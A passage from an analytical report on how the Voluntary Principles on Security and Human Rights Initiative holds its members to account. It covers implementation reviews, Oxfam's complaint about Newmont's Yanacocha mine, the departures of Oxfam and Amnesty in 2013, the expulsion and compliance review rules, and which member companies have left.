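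Part of the presentation should cover security and human rights risks, any assurance processes the member has, and lessons learned. The member chooses which risks to discuss in consultation with the reviewers. It is otherwise largely free to decide what to present, and many members have presented either their global policies or a single site. A company with one troubled mine and ten without serious problems could talk mostly about one of the ten, unless the reviewers or the Board pushed it to do otherwise.

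Nobody records the session. The Secretariat writes a brief summary, which members can request. It also sends the presenter any questions there was no time for, and the presenter has 14 days to answer them in writing. The Secretariat then posts the questions and answers under the same confidentiality terms as the presentation. If members make recommendations, the presenter receives them within a month. The framework does not require full members to plan how they will act on these recommendations, nor does it require a later check on whether they have done so.

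The framework also does not bar reviewers who have financial ties to the presenter. Under the Governance Rules, members with such ties are to stay out of relevant decisions, but a review does not end in a decision. An NGO that trains a company's guards for a fee could therefore be one of the company's two reviewers.

### From verification to implementation review

Before 2015, some NGOs had demanded outside checks. In March 2015, the Plenary met in London and adopted a motion requiring all full members to give presentations to verify their efforts. The US Department of State's *United States Assumes Chair of the Voluntary Principles on Security and Human Rights Initiative* (2015) describes the new verification frameworks as a "credible and practical system" for assessing implementation.

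The motion does not seem to have bound everyone at first, since the Initiative also says the presentations became mandatory for all full members in 2019. Under the Voluntary Principles Initiative's *Corporate Pillar Verification Framework* (2019), three volunteers from each pillar presented case studies at the Plenary, and the other members were invited to give a one-hour online presentation to a working group. Companies chose their own indicators then too.

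In 2024, the Initiative renamed the presentations "implementation reviews". The Governance Rules of May 2024 still call for a presentation that "provides verification" of a member's efforts, so the change probably came later that year. The Voluntary Principles Initiative's *Guidance on Making a Voluntary Principles Implementation Review (formerly Verification) Presentation* (2025) calls only for a presentation on those efforts.

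The Initiative has only partly changed its vocabulary. In 2019 it defined verification as having "a credible process to verify fulfillment" of members' responsibilities. The 2025 accountability framework uses the same words to define accountability. The Fund for Peace, an NGO member, still writes of "verification meetings" in its *Voluntary Principles Annual Report 2025* (2026).

The process changed much less than its name, and it did not become less strict. The May 2024 rules already required two peer reviewers and gave presenters 14 days to answer leftover questions, though sessions under those rules were shorter, at 45 to 60 minutes.

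### Peer review or verification

An implementation review is a peer review in which the reviewers work mainly from the member's own slides. They do not have to visit a site, inspect incident files or interview anyone who lives nearby, and nobody issues a finding on whether the member complied. The new name is more accurate than the old one, because verification ordinarily means that someone independent compares a claim with evidence and says whether the evidence supports it.

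The Initiative's framework calls the presentations "at the core, an accountability mechanism" that must allow members to assess whether the presenter is complying with the Principles. Members can do this only to the extent that the presenter is truthful or the reviewers already know the site.

Good reviewers could still ask a company specific questions. If AngloGold Ashanti presented on 2025, a reviewer could ask whether its injury count includes the man guards beat at Geita, and whether anyone had briefed the soldiers at Obuasi on the Principles. The company would have to answer in the session or in writing within two weeks. A Ghanaian NGO might know enough to challenge a poor answer, but the reviewers have no power to obtain the documents that would settle these questions.

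#### The case for confidentiality

The Initiative says it does not record reviews "in order to encourage frank discussion among all Members". The ban on quoting or attributing what members say is meant to serve the same purpose. This argument is reasonable, because a security manager may tell other members that the local police commander is violent, but is unlikely to say so in public while that commander's officers guard the mine. A public admission could also be used in a lawsuit, and details about guards or transport routes could help armed robbers. Bickham recalled that disclosure was among the hardest issues to resolve when the OECD drew up its guidance on minerals from conflict areas, partly because of the security risks of publishing gold transport routes.

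The argument justifies closed sessions but not all of the secrecy. The Initiative could publish its register of reviews, with the date and the site each member discussed, without revealing what anyone said. It could also report whether each member had answered every question. Outsiders never see the discussions, so they cannot judge whether confidentiality makes members franker. AngloGold Ashanti's public account of the beating at Geita suggests that companies can admit at least some failures openly.

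#### PAX's criticism

PAX, a member that voted against OMV's admission, writes in its *2025 Annual Report* to the Initiative that some members report meaningfully on how they apply the Initiative's guidance, others partly and others not at all. It argues that this makes the Initiative "not half as credible as it could be". Outsiders cannot assess what membership means, because the Initiative gives no assurance that members respect human rights.

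PAX is right about assurance, because outsiders cannot infer from a company's full membership that anyone independent has checked its conduct. The public record also supports the complaint about uneven reporting, although the gaps are largest among governments and NGOs, and PAX's own report gives little detail in places. PAX wrote "Nothing to report" under "Procedures", where the 2024 guidelines ask an NGO to summarise the findings of its review.

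## Oxfam's complaint against Newmont and the NGO departures of 2013

The Participation Criteria of 2007 let members make formal complaints about each other. Oxfam America, the US branch of the aid organisation, complained that year about the mining company Newmont and the security forces at its Yanacocha gold mine in Peru. The complaint led to an independent review of the mine's security. Oxfam left the Initiative in April 2013 because members still had not made independent assurance a condition of membership, and Amnesty International left six weeks later.

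### The dispute procedure

Only a Participant could complain, and only about another Participant's "sustained lack of efforts" to implement the Principles or help others implement them. People living near a mine therefore had to persuade a Participant to take up their case. Even then, the test might have been hard to meet, because a company whose guards had shot someone could reply that it had made an effort by training the guards, checking their backgrounds and investigating the shooting.

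The Voluntary Principles Initiative set out these steps in its published criteria:

1. The two members try to resolve the matter through direct talks.
2. If the talks fail, the complainant sends a written grievance to the Board. The accused member has 30 days to reply if it wishes.
3. The Board decides whether the concerns rest on reliable information and whether consultations would strengthen the Initiative. If so, it refers the matter to the Secretariat within 60 days of receiving the grievance.
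4. The Secretariat mediates for up to six months, or longer if both sides agree. The Board can bring in an outside mediator if either side objects to the Secretariat.
5. Either side may take the matter to the next Plenary, whatever the result of the mediation. The Plenary can set actions and deadlines, make a member inactive or expel it.

The criteria do not make clear whether a complainant could still go to the Plenary if the Board refused to refer its grievance. They also do not provide for a site visit, a finding on the facts or compensation for victims.

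Some of the rules helped NGOs. The company or government involved was expected to pay for the mediation, but if any party objected, the Board would look for other funding. A Board member that was party to a grievance could not help decide it. If the two sides reached an agreement, the Board was to keep a copy and check periodically that they were honouring it.

Some of these rules may not have existed when Oxfam complained. BSR's *The Voluntary Principles on Security & Human Rights Plenary adopts Formal Participation Criteria* (2007) dates the criteria's adoption to the Plenary of 7 and 8 May 2007 and mentions a dispute process without describing it. A June 2007 trade report carried by 3BL Media adds that the Board would report to the Plenary, which could vote to expel a member. Neither account mentions deadlines.

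The Initiative's published criteria refer to the 2007 meeting in the past tense, so someone edited them after that meeting. FIDH gives what may be an older version, which has the same limits of 30 days, 60 days and six months but requires the Board to reach consensus before referring a grievance. The deadlines could therefore date from 2007. The rule on who pays does not appear in FIDH's version and may be a later addition.

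The Voluntary Principles Initiative left the whole procedure out of its Membership Obligations of December 2025, and the Board now handles alleged breaches through the Compliance Review Process.

### The allegations

Yanacocha, in the Cajamarca region of northern Peru, was Latin America's largest gold mine. Newmont ran it and held most of the shares in Minera Yanacocha, the joint venture that owned it. The other shareholders were the Peruvian company Buenaventura and the IFC, which also lent money to Dinant. Newmont had joined the Principles in 2001.

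Oxfam America's *Oxfam calls on mining company to respect human rights* describes a complaint about three incidents in 2006 and 2007. The first was the killing of a farmer, Isidro Llanos Chavarría, in August 2006. According to *The Golden Rule* (2010), an article from ASIS International, an association of security professionals, farmers had blocked the road to the mine for a week, first demanding jobs and then protesting about the environment. Some threw stones at the police, and someone shot Llanos dead during the clash.

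The second incident concerned GRUFIDES, an NGO that works with communities near the mine. In late 2006, two of its leading figures, the priest Marco Arana and the lawyer Mirtha Vásquez, received anonymous death threats, and someone secretly filmed them. Oxfam America said that Peruvian journalists had traced the surveillance to people with ties to Forza, the private company that guarded the mine.

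The third was probably an eviction in 2007. Villagers from Totorcocha entered the mine's land to protest that Yanacocha had not paid them for work on a drinking-water project. In Oxfam's account, Forza's guards forced them out, several people were hurt, and 13 ended up at the local police station.

Newmont denied any involvement in the threats or the surveillance. Oxfam replied that the company had still not publicly distanced itself from them, although Oxfam had been urging it to act since early 2007. Oxfam asked Newmont for an independent investigation of the abuses and a public statement in Peru condemning the threats.

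### Mediation and Costa's review

Newmont and Oxfam entered mediation in 2007. It lasted about two years, compared with the six months in the published criteria. Newmont and Oxfam agreed that Newmont and Yanacocha would commission an independent review of the mine's security and publish an unedited summary of the main findings and recommendations.

Gino Costa, a former interior minister and deputy ombudsman for human rights in Peru, carried out the review in March and April 2009 and spent three days at the mine. He interviewed executives, police, community leaders, NGOs and two of the three security contractors, and went through the security team's documents. Since the review took only two months, the two sides may have spent much of the two years agreeing on what he should do.

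Costa (2009) reported in *Comprehensive Review of Minera Yanacocha's Policies* that Yanacocha paid a bonus to the police officers stationed at the mine and made a contribution to the police force itself. The company also bought information from two private firms, Explosupport in the city of Cajamarca and Andrick Service in the surrounding villages. These contracts are relevant to the surveillance allegations, although Costa did not link either firm to the filming of Arana and Vásquez.

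Costa found that Yanacocha had no procedure for investigating human rights abuses by its security forces. He thought the police had generally acted in line with the Principles, except in specific incidents such as the protest where Llanos died. But he warned that working for the mine made the police look less neutral to local people.

He recommended that Yanacocha consider ending its contracts with Forza and both information firms. He based this on public information about the human rights records of the firms' directors and on the damage to Yanacocha's reputation. He also wanted the security contractors to swear that they employed no serving soldiers or police and had no ties to state intelligence agencies.

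Oxfam had asked for an investigation of the abuses, but Costa's job was to review policies and practices. His summary does not establish who shot Llanos or who threatened the GRUFIDES staff, and does not mention the eviction at Totorcocha. The victims and their families therefore learned little about what had happened to them.

Yanacocha published the summary on 30 June 2009. In a statement reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Minera Yanacocha releases independent review of security and human rights policies* (2009), the company said it and Newmont were the first to take part in such an exercise under the Principles. Oxfam called the case a "critical first test" of the complaints mechanism and said the Initiative's credibility depended on Newmont carrying out the recommendations.

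### What Newmont carried out

Newmont and Yanacocha drew up an action plan with deadlines from the end of 2009 to 2011. Most of what is known about the early results comes from Lee Langston, Newmont's security director for South America, whom ASIS International interviewed for its 2010 article. The table compares his account with the findings of a later inquiry into a land dispute at the same company.

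| Costa's recommendation, 2009 | Newmont's account, 2010 | Findings of the later inquiry, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Create an office to assess risks and resolve conflicts | The office now looks into all allegations, including rumours and press reports | No risk assessment specific to the land dispute |
| Set up a way to investigate alleged abuses | Committees review every use of force | No comprehensive investigation of the security concerns |
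| Publish the agreement with the police and write the Principles into it | Still unpublished; Yanacocha aimed to make it more transparent by the end of 2010 | The agreement in force from 2011 to 2015 did not mention the Principles |
| Give police at the mine anti-riot equipment and no firearms | Yanacocha supplied helmets and shields but was reluctant to supply non-lethal weapons | Non-lethal weapons were available |
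| Consider ending the contracts with Forza and the two information firms | Not mentioned | The guards came from another company, Securitas |

The last row does not prove that Newmont dropped Forza because of the review. The 2016 inquiry dated the Securitas contract to February 2012 but also named Securitas among those accused of violence in August 2011. These two statements are hard to reconcile unless Securitas had worked at the mine under an earlier contract or had taken over another firm's business. It is also unclear what happened to the two information contracts.

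Langston told ASIS International that roadblocks fell from 25 in 2007 to one in 2009, and that conflicts involving physical force fell from 64 to six. These are the company's own counts. Costa's review can explain little of the drop because Yanacocha published it halfway through 2009. Oxfam's complaint may have helped earlier, since Yanacocha began training staff and contractors in human rights in 2008, while the mediation was under way. About 3,000 people took the basic course in its first year. Local politics could also have contributed.

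### The Acuña land dispute

In 2011 Yanacocha came into conflict with a family of farmers, Máxima Acuña de Chaupe, her husband Jaime Chaupe and their children, over a plot of about 25 hectares called Tragadero Grande. The plot was on the site of Conga, a planned gold and copper mine that would have cost $4.8 billion. The couple had bought the right to use the plot from a relative in 1994. Yanacocha traced its claim to communal land bought in 1995 and 1996 by another company, whose assets Yanacocha later acquired.

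Peruvian law lets the rightful holder of land remove intruders without a court order, but only within 15 days of discovering them. This deadline gave Yanacocha a reason to act before it had looked into the family's claim. On 11 August 2011, it tried to install a guard post on the plot. The family accused guards and police of beating them, while Yanacocha said that nobody had used physical force.

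Newmont paid for a fact-finding mission in 2015, after years of criticism from NGOs. RESOLVE, a US non-profit that mediates disputes, appointed the former Canadian ambassador Tim Martin to lead it, and Costa joined its advisory group. The mission's report, *Tragadero Grande* (Martin, Cervantes Rodriguez and colleagues, 2016), drew on 281 documents and interviews with 101 people.

They found no conclusive evidence that Yanacocha had violated the family's human rights. Medical certificates confirmed injuries but not their date or cause, and the video footage did not establish what the police had done. The evidence was inconclusive partly because neither the company nor the authorities had investigated properly at the time.

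Martin and colleagues found that Yanacocha generally complied with the Voluntary Principles, but with three material gaps. It had not assessed the risks of this particular dispute, analysed its root causes, or comprehensively investigated the security concerns. They concluded that the company's failure to consider human rights had helped put the family at risk, and that it had chosen eviction and litigation over dialogue.

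Two of the three gaps closely match weaknesses that Costa identified in 2009. Newmont said in 2010 that it had fixed them, and the new office and committees may have worked well in other cases. But they did not prevent the same failures a year later, in a dispute that became internationally known. Acuña won the Goldman Environmental Prize in 2016 for her resistance to the mine.

The police agreement is a clearer case of Yanacocha not following a recommendation. Costa had asked in 2009 for a reference to the Principles, so the company had plenty of time to include one in the agreement that began in 2011, but it did not. A critical article on the trade site Mining.com, *Newmont's own investigation shows it violated international standards, and its own*, drew attention to this omission, which the mission's report had noted.

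The article also quotes the family's lawyer, Mirtha Vásquez, one of the two people whose harassment had led to Oxfam's complaint. Vásquez went too far in saying the report confirmed that Acuña's claims were valid, because the mission found the evidence on the land rights contradictory and left the question to the courts. Her criticism that Yanacocha had not met its own commitments was much better supported.

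Newmont's funding does not seem to have softened the findings. Martin and colleagues worked without a confidentiality clause and wrote that their funding did not depend on the outcome. Newmont may have had more influence over the scope, since it agreed the four questions with RESOLVE. The mission also depended on Yanacocha for many documents, and some of the most important arrived only in the mission's final weeks.

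### What the complaint achieved

Newmont could have filed annual reports for years without revealing that Yanacocha had no procedure for investigating abuses. The complaint brought in an outsider who could question executives and contractors, and whose conclusions Newmont had agreed not to edit. It also produced a public list of recommendations, so outsiders can now compare the police agreement with what Costa asked for.

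However, nearly all of this required Newmont's consent. The criteria did not require an accused company to accept an outside reviewer or publish the results. If Newmont and Oxfam had not agreed on a public summary, the Initiative's confidentiality rules would have kept the findings from outsiders.

Newmont had good reasons to cooperate. Peruvian journalists had already reported on the surveillance, human rights bodies of the United Nations and the Organization of American States had looked into it, and Oxfam was criticising the company in public. A company facing less publicity could have attended the mediation for six months and agreed to nothing. Oxfam could then have gone to the Plenary, but would have needed other companies' votes to get that company expelled.

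The complaint also needed an NGO like Oxfam, which had good information from the area and enough staff to pursue a case about one mine for two years. Small NGOs would struggle to do this even if someone else paid for the mediator. Oxfam had no power to inspect the mine afterwards. The Board was supposed to check on any agreement, but it is unclear whether it did so at Yanacocha.

FIDH writes that members have used the procedure several times, but it names only Oxfam's case. Confidentiality makes it hard to know whether the other cases had better or worse results.

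### Why Oxfam and Amnesty left

NGOs had wanted outside investigations since before the procedure existed. In February 2006, seven of them, including Oxfam America, Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, issued a joint statement protesting that the members had failed to agree on participation criteria at the last Plenary (Amnesty International, *NGO Response to the Voluntary Principles Participation Criteria*, 2006). The NGOs asked for reporting guidelines and for a process to appoint investigative panels and recommend remedies when a member did not comply, both by 2007 at the latest. They warned that progress would largely determine whether they could stay.

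That May, BSR (2006) announced that the detailed rules on governance and reporting were still "under development". The 2007 criteria gave the NGOs part of what they had asked for. Members would have to report every year and could face a complaint, but the complaint led to mediation, with no investigative panel. Benedetta Lacey of Amnesty International UK said at the time that NGOs were pleased overall, according to 3BL Media. She added that the key test was whether companies would commit to reporting and to applying the Principles on the ground.

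Six years later, on 16 April 2013, Oxfam America announced that it was leaving the Initiative (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Oxfam leaves Voluntary Principles for Security and Human Rights multi-stakeholder initiative*, 2013). Oxfam said it was leaving largely because more than ten years of discussion had produced no meaningful progress on independent assurance. It believed that assurance should be a condition of membership and encouraged the remaining members to push for it.

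Amnesty International told the Secretariat on 29 May that it was leaving too. In its public statement, Amnesty International (2013) said it had been concerned for some years about the Initiative's failure to develop robust accountability systems for companies. It wanted companies and security providers held to account for their part in abuses, and no longer believed that membership could achieve this. It still supported the Principles themselves and planned to use them in its campaign for laws that would make companies assess the human rights risks of their security arrangements.

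Oxfam wanted independent checks of what companies said about themselves. Amnesty wanted consequences for abuses and remedies for victims, which such checks alone would not provide. Even if an auditor reported that a company had ignored a killing by its guards, the company could remain a member in good standing.

The Yanacocha case may have influenced Oxfam's decision to leave, since it had shown what an outside reviewer could find. But Oxfam did not give it as the main reason, and its departure should not be read as a verdict on the complaint.

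### The argument over independent assurance

Several member companies took part in a volunteer group on key performance indicators, according to a summary of members' annual reports on the Dutch senate's website. The group was independent of the Initiative and was developing ways to validate how companies applied the Principles. Oxfam was probably referring to this work when it praised some companies' efforts to develop indicators "on the margins" of the Initiative, but it objected that companies could choose whether to use them.

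One argument for letting companies choose their own indicators is that performance under the Principles is hard to measure. The consultancy twentyfifty made this point in a 2007 report for BP, which 3BL Media summarised. Success often means that an incident, such as a shooting at the gate, did not happen. A year without a shooting could result from careful training or from luck, and a single score would not show which. A company that designs its own indicators can at least fit them to the risks at its sites.

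Companies also worried about disclosure. IHRB's *Have the Voluntary Principles Realised Their Full Potential?* (2010), by a facilitator of that year's Plenary who had represented Amnesty in the original talks, accepts that companies sometimes have good reasons for secrecy. But he wanted better information than workshop attendance figures, and thought it at least as important to know whether the training had changed anyone's behaviour.

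The difficulty of measuring abuses that did not happen is a good argument against ranking companies, but a weaker one against independent assurance, which can check whether a company has safeguards in place. Costa looked for a procedure to investigate abuses and found that Yanacocha had none. Martin and his colleagues looked for a risk assessment of the land dispute and did not find one. An outside assessor could make similar checks at other mines and publish the conclusions without revealing sensitive details.

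Cost is a more serious difficulty. One mine took Costa two months, so a company with dozens of sites could probably afford to have only some of them checked each year. A strict rule might also drive away companies that would otherwise accept some scrutiny from NGOs. Still, the members could have started with sites where someone had died, or with companies that wanted to become full members. The implementation reviews they later made compulsory did not meet Oxfam's demand.

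Most of the other NGOs stayed. IHRB counted nine NGO members in March 2010, and six of them were still on FIDH's list for April 2021: the Fund for Peace, Human Rights Watch, International Alert, Pact, PAX and Search for Common Ground. Human Rights First was no longer on the list. Four of the six, including PAX under its earlier name of Pax Christi, had signed the protest of 2006, so they stayed despite being dissatisfied with the rules.

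According to IHRB, the NGOs were willing to take part in the dialogue but recognised its limits. NGO members said they used their membership for work such as teaching partners about the Principles and bringing people together to discuss security problems, according to the summary on the Eerste Kamer's site. Staying also let them question companies and vote on new members, as PAX later did with OMV.

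When Oxfam left, it gave up those rights and the right to file a grievance. After April 2013, if Acuña's family or GRUFIDES wanted to bring the land dispute before the Initiative, they had to find another member willing to file a complaint, as Oxfam had in 2007.

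## Suspension and expulsion: the rules and the known record

Members have been able to expel each other since 2007, but there is no known case of a member being suspended or expelled for breaching the Voluntary Principles. Oxfam and Amnesty International left the Initiative by choice. There may be cases that outsiders don't know about, because the Initiative keeps its proceedings confidential and does not usually explain why a member has left.

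### From notice to expulsion

The Voluntary Principles Initiative's Governance Rules of May 2024 set out these steps:

1. The Secretariat or any full member notifies the Board that a member is not meeting its core obligations, such as filing annual reports, paying fees or attending the Plenary.
2. The Board reviews the matter. If it agrees, it writes to the member and sets a deadline for putting things right, generally 6 to 24 months away.
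3. If the member misses the deadline and the two sides reach no other arrangement, the Board may recommend inactive status. The Plenary votes on it.
4. An inactive member cannot vote or attend the Plenary, pillar meetings or working groups. It can ask for reinstatement, which also needs a Plenary vote.
5. If the member stays inactive for two years without making reasonable efforts to fix the problem, the Board may recommend expulsion. The Plenary votes again.
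6. The Initiative removes the expelled member from its website. The former member may apply again after 12 months, through the normal admission process.

The deadline and the two years of inactive status add up to 30 to 48 months, plus the time spent waiting for meetings. Suppose a member complained about a company in April 2026, just after that year's Plenary, and the Board wrote to the company in June. With a six-month deadline, the Plenary could declare the company inactive in March 2027 and expel it in March 2029, almost three years after the complaint. With a 24-month deadline, the Plenary could declare the company inactive in March 2029 and expel it in March 2031, almost five years after the complaint.

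The Board could shorten some of the waiting. If the Board approves, the government that chairs it can call an extraordinary Plenary by teleconference at three weeks' notice. The Board could also set a deadline shorter than six months, since the range is only a "general expectation". But the two years of inactive status are fixed.

This patience is much better suited to a small NGO that misses a report because it has lost its funding than to a company whose guards keep injuring people. For complaints about a "sustained lack of efforts" to apply the Principles, however, the 2024 rules refer members to the grievance procedure, which could be much quicker.

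A member can also resign at any time, and its resignation takes effect when the Board receives written notice. Only expelled members must wait 12 months before reapplying. A company that expects to lose the vote therefore has a good reason to resign first.

An expelled company loses the right to call itself a member, but little else. It could still announce that it follows the Principles, as any outsider may.

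Outsiders may not be able to tell which members are inactive. The rules require the Initiative to remove expelled members from its website, but not to identify inactive ones. The online member list labels Engaged members and shows nobody as inactive, so either there are no inactive members or the Initiative does not mark them. If it does not mark them, a company could lose its vote and still cite its membership to defend itself, as Dinant did in 2023.

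### Recusal

Under the Voluntary Principles Initiative's 2019 rules, only NGOs had to recuse themselves from votes about a business partner, so a company could vote on the expulsion of its own joint-venture partner. The duty is now broader.

The wider duty may make little difference, because the Initiative also changed how it counts votes. The 2019 rules applied the 75% threshold to the members "voting" in each pillar, while the 2024 rules apply it to everyone present.

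Suppose all 29 full company members attended a vote on expelling one of them, and the accused company and seven of its business partners recused themselves. If the other 21 companies all voted for expulsion, they would make up only 72% of the 29, and the motion would fail. The seven partners' recusals would have the same effect as votes against expulsion. The motion would pass if recused members counted as absent, but the rules do not settle whether they do.

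The rules also do not expressly stop a member from voting on its own expulsion. This could matter when the Plenary considers expelling an active member. Inactive members have already lost their vote.

### Expulsion after a grievance

Under the grievance procedure in the Voluntary Principles Initiative's Participation Criteria, the Plenary could expel a member as soon as it received a complaint after mediation. The procedure did not require a period of inactive status first.

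Under the procedure's time limits, a case could be ready for the Plenary after about eight months. If the annual Plenary had just taken place, the parties might have to wait almost another year. The process would therefore take roughly 8 to 20 months, compared with at least 30 on the other route. A longer mediation, like the one between Oxfam and Newmont, would add to that time.

If the Plenary instead gave the member a list of actions to take, the case could slow down again. Another member could later ask the Board to check on progress, and if the accused member had materially failed to act, the Plenary could declare it inactive. After the member had been inactive for 24 months, the Plenary could consider expelling it.

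Companies were probably more likely to vote for a list of actions than for expulsion. Many of them work with the same armies and police forces, and a company that voted to expel another over a shooting would have to expect the same treatment after a shooting at its own mine.

### The Compliance Review Process

In December 2024 the Board approved a new procedure, the Voluntary Principles Initiative's Compliance Review Process. The Board no longer has to wait for a full member to file a grievance. It can consider an allegation that reaches it through, for example, any member or the Secretariat. Someone who lives near a mine could therefore write to the Secretariat directly, but the Board would not have to act on the letter.

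The Board can look into four kinds of matter:

- an alleged failure to follow the Principles, or signs that a member's systems for applying them do not work;
- a merger or acquisition that raises questions;
- an administrative failure, such as unpaid fees;
- behaviour that could bring the Initiative into disrepute.

If the Board finds an allegation credible and significant enough, it begins a "Multistakeholder Dialogue", in which it gathers information from whomever it considers appropriate. It might meet the accused member alone, hold a session with that member's pillar, or invite other members and observers. It then decides whether to go further.

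#### The five termination thresholds

If the Board does go further, it considers whether the allegation would meet one of five termination thresholds if the evidence supported it to the Board's "reasonable satisfaction":

1. **Non-implementation:** a serious or sustained unwillingness or inability to apply the Principles, or to help apply them, in good faith.
2. **Administrative non-compliance:** a sustained neglect of duties such as paying fees, filing reports and taking part in implementation reviews.
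3. **False information:** deliberately and knowingly giving the Initiative false information.
4. **Non-engagement:** a significant or sustained disregard of efforts to resolve material non-compliance through dialogue.
5. **Serious reputational harm:** behaviour likely to bring the Initiative into disrepute, whether or not it has anything to do with the Principles.

If the allegation would not meet any threshold, the Board starts a corrective process. It investigates, asks the member for documents and can require the member to carry out a plan by a deadline. The Board closes the case if the member completes the plan. Failure to complete it counts as a new alleged breach, and the process starts again, possibly at a faster pace. A company could go through this process more than once, although repeated failure should eventually meet the threshold for non-engagement.

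If the allegation would meet a threshold, the Board investigates further and may recommend that the Plenary end the membership. It can instead give the member a plan if it thinks the member can fix the problem.

#### Stricter grounds

The test for non-implementation is stricter than the old one, which required a "sustained lack of efforts". One serious failure can now be enough. A company can also lose its membership if it tried to apply the Principles but could not, so it can no longer defend itself just by showing that it trained its guards.

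However, none of the thresholds mentions deaths or injuries. If soldiers guarding a mine shot a protester, the Board would have to decide whether the shooting reflected the company's unwillingness or inability to apply the Principles. A company that had briefed the soldiers, reported the shooting and pressed for an investigation would probably keep its membership. That seems right, since the company does not command the soldiers and would have done its part under the Principles.

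Making false information a ground for expulsion could be useful because nobody has to check whether annual reports are true. A company that knowingly left a killing out of its casualty table could now face expulsion. The Board would have to show that the omission was deliberate, which would be difficult without the company's incident files. The process requires members to be forthcoming with documents, but the Board cannot force them to hand any over.

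The disrepute ground is the clearest departure from the old rules. A mining company that bribed a tax official could lose its membership even if its guards had an excellent record. The Initiative has an interest in removing such a company because a corrupt member could embarrass all the others. The wording is broad enough that the Board could in theory use it against an NGO that publicly criticised the Initiative, but that seems unlikely because the examples in the text concern illegal conduct, corruption and serious breaches of business ethics.

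#### More power for the Board

The new process gives the Board much more control over complaints. A complainant has no right to take its case to the Plenary, and only the Board recommends termination. Under the old criteria, any full member could ask to read the grievance documents. The Board now shares them only with members who are involved in the case and need them, and those members must sign confidentiality agreements.

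The Board's recommendation to the Plenary includes a "high-level description" of its reasons. Members might therefore have to vote on expelling a company without seeing the evidence. Some might vote no for that reason alone, especially if the company disputes the account.

Any three of the four companies on the Board could block a recommendation, and the case would then probably never reach the Plenary. The 2024 Governance Rules list expulsion among the Plenary's own powers, so the members might still be able to act without the Board, but the Compliance Review Process does not describe how.

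The new text also lacks the old rule that barred a Board member from decisions on its own case. The Governance Rules require a Board member to recuse itself from votes about its business partners, but do not explicitly require this when the member itself is accused of a breach. Presumably the accused member would stand aside, since taking part would be hard to defend.

#### Deadlines and confidentiality

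The new process drops the old time limits, and its only deadlines are those the Board sets in a corrective plan. The Board could investigate an urgent case within weeks and ask for an extraordinary Plenary. It could also leave a case open for years, and a complainant would have no deadline to cite when objecting to the delay.

The duty of confidentiality never expires, even for a member that leaves the Initiative, so an NGO that resigned in protest at the handling of a case could not publish the documents it had received. Some of this secrecy is justified because witnesses may live close to the guards or soldiers they accuse. The process requires the parties to protect witnesses and the accused member to make every effort to prevent retaliation. But witness safety is a stronger reason to withhold names and statements than to withhold the result. The Board does not have to tell even the person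 who raised the allegation how the case ended.

The main new right for people outside the Initiative is to complain to the members themselves. Since 1 January 2026, every company and NGO member has had to offer a complaints process to people whose rights it may affect. Member governments must publicise other ways to complain, including the OECD's National Contact Points, which are government offices that mediate complaints about multinational companies. The new right could help people who want compensation for a damaged field, but it is less likely to help someone who thinks the company's guards killed a relative, for the same reasons that Dinant's grievance system received no such allegations.

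### Inactive status since 2024

Neither the Compliance Review Process nor the Voluntary Principles Initiative's Membership Obligations of December 2025 mentions inactive status, so it is unclear whether members can still suspend each other.

The Voluntary Principles Initiative may have kept inactive status in its bylaws, or it may have dropped the status when it moved its legal seat to the United States. The bylaws probably contain the answer, but they appear to be unpublished. The Initiative's 2025 process for Engaged companies also refers to them on the subject of fees.

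If inactive status no longer exists, the Board has no formal sanction between a corrective plan and a recommendation to end membership. This could make removal faster, because a company would no longer spend two years inactive first. It could also make members less willing to punish anyone, because some companies that would never vote to expel a competitor might agree to take away its vote for a year.

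The merger with the Dutch association will also end another possible route to expulsion. Under the Governance Rules, a member that the association expelled under its own articles had to leave the Initiative too.

### Company departures since 2007

Sixteen companies took part in the Initiative in May 2007, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Voluntary Principles on Security & Human Rights Plenary adopts Formal Participation Criteria*. Ten of them are among the 33 companies listed in the Voluntary Principles Initiative's *How we are governed and operate*: Anglo American, BHP, BP, Chevron, ConocoPhillips, ExxonMobil, Freeport-McMoRan, Newmont, Rio Tinto and Shell. The other six no longer take part.

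At least five more companies joined after 2007 and have since left. Inmet Mining and Talisman Energy appear in the Voluntary Principles Initiative's *Summary of Proceedings* (2011). Tullow Oil and Xstrata had joined by March 2013, according to JD Supra's *Participants in the Voluntary Principles Initiative Gather for 2013 Annual Plenary Meeting* (2013). Sherritt filed a report covering 2024 but is no longer on the list.

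The table sorts all 11 by the most likely explanation. The middle column gives the years in which a company appears on one of these lists or filed a report, so it may have stayed longer than the table shows.

| Company | Member in | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Norsk Hydro | 2007 | Merger: its oil and gas business joined Statoil in 2007 |
| Inmet Mining | 2011–2012 | Merger: First Quantum bought it in 2013 |
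| Xstrata | 2013 | Merger: it became part of Glencore in 2013 |
| Talisman Energy | 2011–2012 | Merger: Repsol bought it in 2015 |
| BG Group | 2007–2012 | Merger: Shell bought it in 2016 |
| Marathon Oil | 2007–2012 | Merger: ConocoPhillips bought it in 2024 |
| Hess | 2007–2012 | Probably merger: Chevron bought it in 2025 |
| Occidental Petroleum | 2007–2012 | Unexplained |
| Equinor (formerly Statoil) | 2007–2024 | Unexplained |
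| Tullow Oil | 2013–2024 | Unexplained |
| Sherritt | 2024 | Unexplained |

Mergers probably account for seven of the 11. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Voluntary Principles on Security & Human Rights adopt formal participation criteria* (2007) labels BG Group as part of Shell, but the Initiative gives no reasons for any of these departures, and some of the companies could have resigned before being bought. Hess is the most doubtful case. Chevron completed its purchase of Hess in July 2025, after reports on 2024 were due, but the Initiative lists no public report from Hess for that year. Either Hess filed confidentially or it had already left.

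Most of the seven businesses passed to companies that were members at the time or are members now. An exception was Inmet, which was developing the Cobre Panamá copper mine. Its buyer, First Quantum, is not on the current member list. A mine can therefore leave the Initiative through a takeover, without anyone voting to remove its owner. The Board can now look into a merger that raises questions, but it has no authority over a buyer that is not a member.

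No company is known to have been expelled, and none of the four unexplained departures looks much like an expulsion. Equinor, Tullow and Sherritt submitted reports for 2024 and were no longer on the member list by late October 2026, 18 months after those reports were due. That is too soon for the slower route to expulsion, which generally takes at least 30 months. The members could have removed one of them faster through the Compliance Review Process, but resignation seems much more likely. Less is known about Occidental, which last appears as a member in the Voluntary Principles Initiative's *Chair's Summary of Proceedings* (2012).

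### Evidence of sanctions

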